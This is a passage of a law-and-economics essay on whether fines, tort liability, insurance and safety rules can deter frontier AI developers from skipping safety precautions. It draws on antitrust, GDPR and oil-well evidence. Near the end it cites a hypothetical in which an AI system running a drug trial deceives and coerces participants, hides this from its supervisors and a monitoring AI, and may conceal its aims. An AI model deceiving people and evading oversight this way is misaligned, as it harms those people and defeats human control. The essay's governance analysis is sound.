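Even a fine at the competition-law ceiling would deter only if violations were detected more often than cartel authorities seem to detect cartels. At the AI Act's 3% and a 30% chance of detection, the fine deters only if the lead is worth less than $250 million, which is under two days of this developer's revenue.

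The value of a lead is hard to estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds signs of a significant first-mover advantage in frontier AI, which raises research spending. Gan (2026) tries to calculate the value of a lead in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The first to arrive is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys everyone's stake. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months.

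Gan then asks why developers would go so fast when delay would make them safer. The model adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole race into a cumulative hazard. At racing speed, this total is about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and one more month of delay would lower it by 0.083. Developers are impatient for profit and each bears only part of the risk it creates, but together these can explain passing up a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest for the prize has to account for the rest. However, Gan assumed the racing speed, chose the strength of the contest to fit it, and took the main scenario's 75% figure from a forecasting group's worked example. The model therefore gives the size of incentive that would explain a race of that speed, but does not measure what a real lead earns.

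One reply is that the AI Act binds every developer that sells in Europe. If all of them must run the same test, none falls behind by running it. Gan's results partly support this, since one developer's restraint achieves much less in the model than a rule for all. But a common rule also needs a sufficient penalty. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but carries no penalties and leaves them free to develop as fast as they like. Gan finds that such an accord would leave the pace unchanged, since every developer would still gain just as much from going faster. A fine smaller than the value of the lead has the same defect, because a developer whose rivals all comply can still profit by breaking the rule.

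Customers could also make a hasty release less profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on a developer's AI model and pay part of the cost when it misbehaves. They prefer safer models, and competition among them generally leads to more spending on safety. Audits and fines raise that spending without using public money, though they cut the profits from adopting AI and might slow adoption. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement and fines as large as the regulator needs, and Article 101 guarantees neither. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

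Taking away the developer's lead would deter violations. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and an early enough order would reduce the $2 billion.

### Revenue as a yardstick

Critics of turnover-based fines object that revenue measures neither the harm a company does nor what it gains by breaking the law. Bageri and co-authors use three problems in antitrust to show how such fines can distort conduct.

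Ceilings tied to total revenue create the first distortion. A diversified company faces a higher maximum fine than a specialist for the same offence, which gives it a reason to stay out of new markets. VoxEU's *EU antitrust fines and economic distortions* adds that it also has a reason to split up its business, but calls it doubtful that companies often choose their markets this way. An AI company could more easily lower its maximum fine by using a subsidiary with few sales, if Article 101 turns out to allow it.

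A fine proportional to sales in the affected market can also raise prices, because it works like a tax on revenue. If the expected fine is too small to make a cartel disband, the cartel raises its price above even the monopoly level, since selling less reduces the fine. In one simulation, with a fine of 30% of revenue and a 40% chance of paying it, consumers lose a further 11% of their surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. This hardly matters for the AI Act, because the same equations give a loss of about 0.3% with a 3% fine and a 13% chance of paying it.

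The last problem is more serious for AI developers. Two companies with the same illegal profit can have very different turnovers. Among companies that the Commission had convicted, Bageri and colleagues found turnover of 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass and 117 times profit at Panasonic, so a turnover-based fine could take a share of profit 20 times larger from Panasonic. Such fines also weigh heavily on companies with high research costs, and frontier developers spend enormous sums on research and chips. A fine of 3% of turnover takes 60% of a year's profit from a developer with a 5% profit margin, but only 10% from one with a 30% margin.

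Bageri and co-authors want authorities to base fines on illegal profits, which economists already estimate when courts award damages. This is feasible for a cartel because its prices can be compared with those in a competitive market. There is no similar comparison for a skipped safety test. The main benefit of skipping it may be launching ahead of rivals, and the value of that lead depends on what they would have done otherwise. If nothing has gone wrong, there is no harm to measure either. Turnover is easier to establish because it appears in the company's accounts. For a company that sells only AI, it is also a rough guide to how widely people use its models, and therefore to how many opportunities there are for misuse. But it doesn't indicate the danger of a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, before it has any customers.

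The ceiling could instead be based on the gain or loss from the violation. In American cartel cases, the maximum fine is the greatest of $100 million, twice the offenders' gain and twice the victims' loss. In the launch example, twice the gain is $4.4 billion, which deters whenever the probability of detection is above 50%. An authority would still need to estimate the gain, but it could do so after the launch, using the sales figures. A gain-based ceiling also rises with the value of the lead.

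### Fines below the ceiling

The calculations above use the largest fine that the law allows, and authorities rarely impose it. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, examined 25 fines from 2019 against listed companies. The average fine was about 0.15% of the parent company's revenue and the highest was just over 1%, compared with a ceiling of 4%. Authorities later reduced some of the largest penalties, cutting the one against British Airways' parent from about £190 million to £20 million and Marriott's from £99 million to £18 million.

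Competition fines are heavier, but they too stay well below their ceiling. Ocepek (2026), in *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement*, studied listed companies that the Commission had punished for abusing a dominant market position. The average fine was 0.4% of sales before the EU reformed its enforcement rules in May 2004 and 1.6% afterwards. A few large fines pull those averages up, and the median after the reform was 0.3%.

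For the developer in the example, a fine of 1.6% of turnover is $800 million, and the probability of detection needed to deter it rises from 13% to 25%. At 0.15%, the fine is $75 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would skip the precaution even if it were certain to pay the fine.

Cartel fines have often failed the same test. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing?*, a column based on work at the think tank Bruegel, covers 73 cartels that the Commission punished between 2001 and 2012. It compares the fine with the extra profit from the cartel for the 63 companies with enough sales data. The fine was smaller than the profit in 43% of cases under cautious assumptions, and in 81% under slightly less cautious ones. Those companies would have gained by joining the cartel even if they had known the Commission would catch them.

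*Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* concludes that most of the Commission's recent fines were high enough to deter. It argues that fines cannot be judged against profits alone, because a cartel survives only while its members resist the temptation to undercut one another, and fines affect that balance. This may be right about cartels, but it gives little reason to think fines would deter AI developers, because a developer can skip a test without a rival's cooperation.

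Defenders can fairly answer that average fines mix trivial breaches with grave ones. One of the 25 GDPR fines was €2,000. Deliberately releasing an untested frontier model would be among the gravest breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission could announce in advance that it will start near the maximum when setting fines in such cases. Until it announces this or imposes such a fine, a developer has more reason to plan around the averages.

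### Shareholders pay, managers choose

Shareholders bear the loss when a company is fined, but its managers decide whether to run the test. Delay makes this mismatch worse. According to the Bruegel figures, a cartel case takes four to six years from the start of the investigation, and a company can expect to be punished 10 to 20 years after it decided to break the law. By then the managers responsible may have changed jobs or retired.

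Delay need not weaken the fine's deterrent effect on the company. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1.5 billion due in five years is worth about $930 million today, which raises the threshold from 13% to 21%. But if the developer's turnover, and with it the maximum fine, also grows by 10% a year, the threshold stays at 13%. A manager who expects to leave in three years has less reason to care about the fine, because it would be due after they had left.

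The usual reply is that managers own shares, and that enforcement hurts the share price straight away. Economists test the effect on the share price with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from its normal relationship to the market. Three studies do this for EU competition cases: Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta's *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation*, Günster and van Dijk's *The impact of European antitrust policy* (2016), and *Dawn Raids and Their Effect on the Stock Market* (2023). In these cases, a surprise inspection, or dawn raid, often comes years before the decision.

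| Study | Sample | Average change in share value |
|---|---|---|
| Aguzzoni and colleagues | EU antitrust cases, 1979–2009 | −2.9% at the raid, −3.6% at the decision |
| Günster and van Dijk | 253 companies in 118 EU antitrust cases, 1974–2004 | Almost −5% around the raid, −2% around the decision |
| *Dawn Raids and Their Effect on the Stock Market* | 373 observations from EU cartel cases, 2001–2022 | −2.0% before the decision where a raid had taken place |
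| Ocepek | 18 EU decisions on abuse of dominance, 1990–2014 | −5.6% over the 22 trading days around the decision |
| Ford and colleagues | 25 GDPR fines, 2019 | −1.0% over four trading days |

Share prices do fall, but the fines explain little of the loss. Aguzzoni and co-authors attribute no more than 8.9% of it to the fine, and Günster and van Dijk find that fines and legal costs together leave roughly 75% unexplained. Both teams suspect that investors were mainly writing off the profits of the illegal conduct. If so, most of the fall is not extra punishment, because it only returns the company to what it would be worth without those profits. Günster and van Dijk also infer some damage to reputation, because share prices fell further in cases that newspapers covered more. This reputational effect would carry over best to AI, because a developer caught releasing an untested model could expect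 heavy coverage.

Larger fines did not bring larger falls in Ocepek's sample. The four companies with above-average fines lost 3.3% over those 22 days, and the other fourteen lost 6.2%. Two companies that also had to change specific business practices lost 9.5%. These groups are far too small to be conclusive, but the results don't support the idea that investors punish managers in proportion to the fine.

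The GDPR result is weaker still, because the average loss had disappeared ten trading days after the announcements. Ford and co-authors stress that companies usually lost far more in market value than they paid in fines. Their example is BNP Paribas, which lost nearly €1 billion after a €2,000 fine, but the bank's shares much more likely fell for some other reason.

### Whether fines changed conduct

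A falling share price shows that enforcement costs companies money, but not that it improves their conduct. The best evidence on conduct comes from data protection. In *Regulating data*, Motoki and Pinto (2025) compared American companies exposed to the GDPR with unexposed healthcare, banking and insurance companies, which already worked under stricter data rules. The sample had 1,013 companies, according to the University of East Anglia. After enforcement began in 2018, the exposed companies invested more in data protection and had about ten fewer breaches a year in total, mainly because hacking and malware incidents fell. They also lost 0.7% to 1.1% of their market value in the week when the law became enforceable, and their sales then grew about six percentage points more slowly.

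In *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, Frailey (2024) estimated that the GDPR reduced a measure of stolen data by 60%. Frailey used a new dataset of breaches to compare changes before and after the law between places or companies it affected and those it did not.

Neither result isolates the effect of the fines, because the GDPR also brought new duties, exposure to lawsuits and more attention from company boards. Still, companies raised their spending when the 4% ceiling was new and regulators had imposed hardly any fines under it, which suggests that the threat of a large turnover-based fine can change behavior before anyone pays one. It is less clear that the effect lasts once companies learn that the average fine is 0.15% of revenue.

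The evidence on cartels is more indirect because nobody can count the ones that never formed. In *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi used cartels that were legal in their time and place to approximate what companies would do without enforcement. They ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions about detection and deterrence. Their best estimate is that enforcement deters two thirds of all potential cartel harm, and at least half on the most conservative assumptions. They concede that there is very little hard evidence on the overall rate of deterrence, which is one of their main inputs. Their data also span many countries, including some that send price-fixers to prison, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of fines.

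Some companies kept offending. In a 2010 draft of the event study under the same title, Langus, Motta and Aguzzoni counted five separate infringements by BASF and four each by Bayer and Solvay. Davies and colleagues note that it is common for a company to join several cartels but very rare for a cartel to re-form after detection. Fines, or the orders that came with them, seem to have stopped the particular offence but not kept the company from committing others.

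### From frequent breaches to rare disasters

These findings apply best to frequent violations. Skipping a test, filing a late report and misleading an investigator are ordinary regulatory breaches, and there is no obvious reason developers would respond less to fines for them than other companies do. The main exception is violations that let a developer launch ahead of its competitors, because few companies in the GDPR studies stood to gain billions by neglecting data security for a few months.

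The link between a violation and a catastrophe is much harder to check. Data breaches are common enough for researchers to notice ten fewer a year, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose five developers, each with the risks in the worked example, operate for ten years. The chance of no catastrophe is 95% if they all skip the precaution and 97.5% if they all buy it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the fines had worked or that the precaution was any good. Developers would learn to pass the tests that the Commission checks, and their records would look just as clean if those tests missed the fatal flaw as if they found it.

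Cartel research offers one hint that enforcement restrains the worst offences as well as the petty ones. *Does enforcement deter cartels?* compares the overcharges of legal and illegal cartels and finds fewer illegal cartels with very low or very high overcharges, as its theory of effective deterrence predicts. This finding may not carry over to AI accidents, because a cartel can moderate its price to avoid attention, whereas a developer that skips a precaution does not choose how many people the resulting accident kills.

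Companies also had a long time to learn what EU competition law would cost them. In the 2010 draft's sample, which begins in 1979, Commission decisions before 1998 had no statistically significant effect on share prices. Later decisions, which came after fines had risen and the courts had begun to uphold more of them, cut share prices by about 5%. The Commission has been able to fine AI developers only since August 2026.

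## The case that fines fail when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

A developer with $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for only a tenth of it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay the rest but nobody can collect. Critics of fines and damages argue that this weakens incentives years before any trial, because a developer that knows it can never lose more than $100 billion has no financial reason to guard against greater harm.

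### How insolvency caps liability

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone who owns $30,000 and might cause an accident. That person loses $30,000 whether the damages come to $30,000 or $100,000, and so has no more financial reason to avoid the larger accident than the smaller one. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because the utility would bear so little of that loss itself.

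The general result takes a little algebra. Let *x* be what a developer spends on care each year, and let *q*(*x*) be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which falls as *x* rises, though by less with each extra dollar. As before, *h* is the harm. Let *A* be the most the developer can pay. Society wants the level of care that minimizes

*x* + *q*(*x*)*h*

Under strict liability, a risk-neutral developer never pays more than *A*. When *h* is larger than *A*, it therefore minimizes

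*x* + *q*(*x*)*A*

Once the harm exceeds what a developer can pay, the size of the harm no longer affects how much care it takes. A developer with $100 billion chooses the same level of care whether the catastrophe would cost $200 billion or $10 trillion. Society would want it to keep spending on care until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm, but the developer stops when the last dollar saves it only one dollar in expected payments. If it can pay for only a tenth of the harm, that last dollar still prevents $10 of expected harm, so the developer forgoes a great deal of worthwhile care. If its assets are small enough, even the first dollar of care saves it less than a dollar, and it spends nothing.

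In the running example, the $200 million precaution halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. Because the developer can lose only $100 billion, the precaution cuts its expected payments from $100 million a year to $50 million. The developer skips the precaution because it would spend $200 million to save $50 million. To break even, it would need $400 billion at stake, since the precaution lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, and $400 billion divided by 2,000 is $200 million. This assumes victims always win. If they won half the time, the developer would need $800 billion at stake.

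Limited assets also distort the decision whether to release a model. Without the precaution, this developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages, so it will release any model that earns more than that. But if the model's earnings equal its whole benefit to society, society gains from the release only if the developer takes the precaution and the model earns more than $700 million a year, enough to cover the $200 million precaution and the $500 million of expected harm that remains.

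Beard (1990) and Posey (1993) disputed whether judgment-proof companies always take too little care. *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation* (Mason and Swanson, 1996) summarizes their objection. Money spent on care is money that victims can't collect later, so a company that may go bankrupt is partly spending its victims' money and might spend too much. This effect is negligible for rare disasters. If the developer buys the $200 million precaution, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the money would otherwise have gone to victims, which lowers the precaution's expected cost to the developer by $100,000.

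### Strict liability and negligence

A negligence rule does better with the same assets. Summers had analyzed the difference in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), using a model with risk-neutral injurers and no liability insurance, and Shavell extended the analysis to risk-averse injurers who can insure. Since a developer that takes the required precaution escapes liability under negligence, the precaution saves it twice as much as under strict liability, where it only halves the chance of paying:

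| Most the developer can pay | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $200 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $400 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $1 billion |

The $200 million precaution is worth its cost once a developer has $400 billion in assets under strict liability, or $200 billion under negligence. The developer in the example has $100 billion, so it skips the precaution under either rule. Shavell found the same pattern in general. Under strict liability, care rises gradually with assets. Under negligence, companies with few assets take the same care as they would under strict liability, but at some level of assets, still below the harm they might do, they jump to the full standard of care.

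Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2008), in *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment-Proof Injurers*, found that this advantage is less secure than it looks. Courts normally make a careless defendant pay only if proper care would have prevented the accident. In the example, half of the catastrophes would have happened even with the precaution. If a court could tell which half, a developer that skipped the precaution would pay only for the other half. Its saving from buying the precaution would fall back to $50 million, as under strict liability, and the $400 billion threshold would return. If the court could not tell, the outcome would depend largely on who had the burden of proof, because families would struggle to show that a test nobody ran would have caught the flaw.

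### Fines after the disaster

A fine imposed after a catastrophe adds nothing to deterrence if the victims' claims exceed the developer's assets, because the developer can't lose more than it has. If the claims total $1 trillion and the developer has $100 billion, it loses $100 billion whether the fine is zero or the $1.5 billion maximum under the AI Act. Raising that maximum to 50% of turnover would not change the developer's loss, and neither would adding punitive damages.

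The fine may also reduce what victims receive. If the authorities collected their $1.5 billion first, victims would share $98.5 billion instead of $100 billion. If the fine ranked equally with the victims' claims and everyone received the same proportion of what they were owed, victims would lose about $150 million. American law mostly avoids this when a company liquidates, because the Bankruptcy Code ranks fines and punitive damages behind the claims of ordinary creditors, including the victims. Victims are less protected if the developer pays the fine before it fails.

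The argument applies only to disasters in which the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If victims' claims came to $60 billion, the developer in the example could pay both the claims and the fine, and the fine would add to deterrence in the usual way.

### Ceilings on a solvent company

A statutory ceiling on penalties limits deterrence just as insolvency does, even for a company that could pay more. If the only consequence of a catastrophe for Alphabet were a fine at its Article 101 ceiling of about $12.1 billion, halving a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of paying it would be worth about $6 million a year. Alphabet would have no more financial reason to buy the $200 million precaution than a company whose entire assets were $12.1 billion.

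Tort damages have no such ceiling, but American courts sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A rich developer might therefore not have to pay the full cost of a catastrophe, even if it could afford to.

A cap on what a company can pay is harder to correct for than a low probability of punishment. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat insolvency as a cap on liability and victims' failure to sue as a proportional reduction in it, and show that the two affect incentives differently. Suppose a company does $1 trillion of harm. A cap of $100 billion and a one in ten chance of paying in full both reduce its expected payment to $100 billion. For a smaller accident that does $50 billion of harm, the cap has no effect, while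 the one in ten chance reduces the expected payment to $5 billion. Courts could offset the low chance by multiplying damages by ten if the company could pay them, but multiplying damages has no effect once the company has reached its cap.

Conduct-based fines mostly avoid the insolvency problem, because the developer pays them while it is still solvent and they reflect only one year's added risk. The AI Act's ceiling limits these fines much more than the developer's assets do. The developer's $100 billion covers the optimal fine for skipping the precaution if the authorities catch at least one violation in 200, but the ceiling is high enough only if they catch at least one in three.

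The ceiling on fines matters more as the potential harm grows. If the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm, skipping the precaution would add $5 billion a year of expected harm. A precaution with the same effect would be worth buying at $2 billion a year, but a developer certain to pay the maximum fine every year would still save $500 million a year by skipping it.

### Small companies and hazardous work

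The theory predicts that risky work will move to companies with few assets to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied occupational hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. Damages can be very large, and the delay gives companies time to find ways to avoid paying, such as spinning off the dangerous stage of production into a separate small company. Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, a period in which liability rules changed. In a later chapter on the same work, they link the rule changes to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that divestiture may be a significant problem.

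Entry figures don't show why a company was founded, though, and a small contractor may simply be cheaper. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes a case in which at least the result is clear. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and Kepone dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32 and never paid.

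Alberini and Austin also tested how common it was for companies to pass riskier processes to smaller firms partly sheltered from liability. They used reports of toxic spills from 1987 to 1995, a period when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. States with more serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After allowing for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability appeared to make spills less serious, which suggests that it deterred some firms. They also found signs that the practice of passing risk to smaller firms was widespread. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* makes the weaker claim that small firms may have specialized in riskier work, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

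Owners can also take the money out and liquidate the company before the claims arrive. Mason and Swanson call this looting, and show that it can be the most profitable choice when liabilities are large and far off. An AI disaster would probably leave less time for it than a disease that develops slowly, since victims of a cyberattack know at once that something has happened. Subcontracting is a more realistic way to avoid liability. A developer can't hand a frontier training run to a company with almost no assets, but it could license its model to thinly funded businesses that run the riskiest agents, or put those agents in a subsidiary of its own.

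### The Texas oil wells

The best evidence comes from Texas, which passed a law in June 2001 to stop oil and gas operators from leaving their environmental costs behind in bankruptcy. The law required operators to post a bond, a form of insurance against costs they might not be able to pay themselves. The requirement took effect for each operator when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare the output of companies that already had a bond with that of similar companies that did not need one yet.

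Many small operators left. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, the yearly exit rate rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28% left in the rollout year, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The smallest 80% also cut their output by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

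The damage fell too. Companies that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that small drillers accounted for the improvement while large ones barely changed. Blowouts, uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51% when measured against Louisiana, which had no such reform. The blowout figures are the least reliable of these because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies and had to use statewide totals.

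These results fit the judgment-proof theory closely. The companies that changed were the ones that could previously have avoided paying for the harm they caused, and those with the worst records tended to leave the market. However, insurers set premiums partly on an operator's safety record, so some of the improvement may be due to the insurers rather than to the money the bond put at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two separate remedies, which have problems of their own.

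Companies continued to pass liabilities to weaker firms after the reform. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a follow-up study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change operator in a typical year. Five years after a transfer, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had kept the same operator, and the gap was largest for wells transferred to small firms. Some sales may be legitimate because a small company with low costs may keep an old well producing for longer, but that does not explain why new owners more often left non-producing wells unplugged.

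### What the largest developers can pay

A frontier developer can pay for far more harm than the typical Texas driller. Three fifths of the operators in Boomhower's data earned less than about $251,000 a year, while plugging a single well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. At $10 million for each death, a developer with $100 billion could compensate the families of 10,000 people. That is far above California's threshold for a catastrophe, so liability can deter a wide range of disasters that the law already calls catastrophic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* likewise argues that insolvency limits the liability of companies with considerable assets only in large catastrophes.

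Liability can still lead a developer to guard against a disaster it couldn't pay for if the same precaution also prevents accidents it could pay for. Suppose the $200 million precaution also halves a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that does $40 billion of harm. The developer can pay for that accident in full, so the precaution saves it another $200 million a year on average. Together with the $50 million from the worst case, that is more than the precaution costs. Better security for a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, might work this way because it guards against ordinary thieves as well as terrorists. A safeguard that matters only in the very worst cases doesn't bring these extra savings, and liability is weakest in those cases.

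Whether a firm can pay depends on its wealth relative to the harm it causes. A driller with $251,000 of revenue and three wells to plug may be able to cover a larger share of what it owes than a developer with $100 billion that has caused $1 trillion of damage. Wealth also varies greatly among frontier developers, and a young laboratory with a small fraction of Alphabet's money may train a model as dangerous as Alphabet's.

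### Owners who fear losing the company

The owners may have more to lose than the victims can collect. Much of a developer's market value comes from expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out. Suppose investors value the developer at $500 billion, but after a catastrophe the owners would lose all of it and victims could recover only $100 billion from what remained. Halving a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of that loss is worth $250 million a year to the owners, so they would buy the $200 million precaution after all. Founders with most of their wealth in one company might pay even more, because they cannot spread the risk as ordinary shareholders can.

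This is a serious objection to the judgment-proof argument, although it does little to support fines. The owners in this example fear losing their customers and their company, and a fine would add nothing if they had already lost everything. They also have less to fear when the company is worth less, and such a company may have the most reason to hurry. A developer that has fallen behind its rivals may be worth $100 billion and see a hasty release as its only way to catch up. The precaution then saves its owners $50 million a year, as in the original calculation.

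For a fine to deter the owners, they must also believe in the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists overconfident and optimistic founders among the features of the AI industry that may distort decisions about safety. If the founders of the $500 billion company think a catastrophe is a quarter as likely as it really is, they expect the precaution to save about $63 million a year, and they skip it. Hope of a government rescue also discourages the precaution, because it lowers the loss they expect.

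### Safety rules alongside liability

If damages cannot make a company careful enough, the state can require the precaution directly. Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that it is cheaper to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm or would often escape being sued.

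Frontier AI gives strong reasons for both tort liability and regulation. Developers know far more than any regulator about their own models, which favors liability. But the worst harms would exceed developers' assets, and victims may not know whom to sue, which favors regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who never learns that a criminal used an AI system to steal their bank login. They conclude that regulation would be the better choice if governments had to pick one, but that tort law should supplement it.

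A companion paper by Shavell, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), explains why combining liability with regulation can work better than using either alone. Companies differ in how dangerous they are, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $40 million a year. At a developer with a dangerous model, it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, which prevents $500 million of expected harm. At a developer with a safer model, it lowers the chance by 1 in 50,000, which prevents $20 million. Requiring both to buy it would waste money at the safer developer. Under liability, only the first developer would buy it, even though neither can pay more than $100 billion, because the safeguard reduces the first developer's expected liability by $50 million a year and the second's by only $2 million. The regulator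 can therefore require the basic $200 million precaution of everyone, which liability would not have produced, and leave the extra safeguard to liability. More generally, Shavell finds that the legal minimum should be lower than it would be under regulation alone.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a similar conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), but they assumed that companies could pay and did not know what standard of care a court would apply. Under a negligence rule, these companies may take too much or too little care, depending on how uncertain they are. A legal minimum corrects for too little care. Lawmakers should set it below the ideal level because liability still encourages companies to take more care than the minimum. The uncertainty is acute for frontier AI because courts have decided few, if any, cases about general-purpose models. A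 safety statute also reduces this uncertainty, since American courts often treat a violation as strong evidence of negligence.

Both theories work only if a regulator can set a sensible minimum standard and the penalty is large enough to make companies meet it. SB 53's maximum penalty is far too small to make a company take the $200 million precaution, while the AI Act's is large enough if the chance of detection is above 13%.

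Even full compliance would leave too many dangerous models on the market. Shavell noted in 1986 that companies subject to safety rules do not pay for the harm that remains after they comply. A developer that takes the $200 million precaution and faces strict liability expects to pay only $50 million a year of the $500 million in expected harm that remains. It will release any model that earns more than $250 million a year, although society gains only from those that earn more than $700 million.

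## The case for charging developers for risk before a catastrophe

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay for the risk of one. In the running example, a developer that does not take the precaution exposes the public to $1 billion of expected harm a year, which is only 2% of its turnover. The difficulty is finding an occasion to collect the money. Courts could collect it after near misses, incidents that did limited harm but could have become catastrophes. Insurers could collect it in yearly premiums. Or the law could make rivals liable for whatever a developer cannot pay, which would give them a reason to watch it.

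### Punitive damages for near misses

While California was debating SB 1047, Anthropic urged legislators to rely on deterrence and to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they actually caused. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replied that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Weil would therefore charge developers earlier, when an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. The developer would compensate the victims as usual and also pay punitive damages, intended more as a price than as a punishment, for the catastrophic risk it took.

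*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil justifies the punitive damages by arguing that the people who deployed the system could not have known it would fail in such a limited way. It might have hidden its aims until it could do much more damage.

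The running example shows how large the award should be. Suppose the developer has a near miss once in 20 years without the precaution and once in 40 years with it. Of the $1 billion in expected harm each year without the precaution, the developer already bears $100 million, because victims of a catastrophe could collect $100 billion from it. The other $900 million is harm it could never pay for. To recover $900 million a year from an event that happens once in 20 years, courts must award

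$900 million × 20 = $18 billion

for each near miss. With the precaution, the harm the developer could never pay for falls to $450 million a year and near misses become half as frequent, so the right award is still $18 billion. The developer's expected yearly costs are then:

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages after a catastrophe | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
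| Punitive damages after near misses | $900 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

The developer saves an amount equal to the expected harm that the precaution prevents, so it buys the precaution for $200 million. These figures exclude compensation for victims of the near misses.

The drug-trial award equals the risk, without the multiplication by 20. This is correct only if every such risk leads to a near miss. In the running example, that method would produce an award of $900 million once in 20 years, or $45 million a year. The precaution would then save the developer about $84 million a year in total, less than half its cost.

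A formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can supply the missing step. One plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that the developer could never pay for. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected loss from harms small enough for the developer to pay for. *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of *E*ₚ across all injuries. If *C*ₜ is the loss the developer should have expected in advance, a near miss that happens once in 20 years causes 20 times the expected annual loss, and the plaintiffs together receive $18 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating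 *C*ₜ from the harm the system has actually done, in which case the plaintiffs would share only $900 million.

### Precautions that prevent only catastrophes

The $18 billion award works because the precaution halves the chance of both near misses and catastrophes. Suppose instead that it halves only the chance of a catastrophe, and near misses still happen once every 20 years. A filter that stops a model from helping to make biological weapons might do this, since it would not stop an agent from deceiving patients. If courts still award $18 billion for each near miss, the developer expects to pay $900 million a year in punitive damages whether or not it buys the precaution. The precaution then saves only the original $50 million, so the developer skips it.

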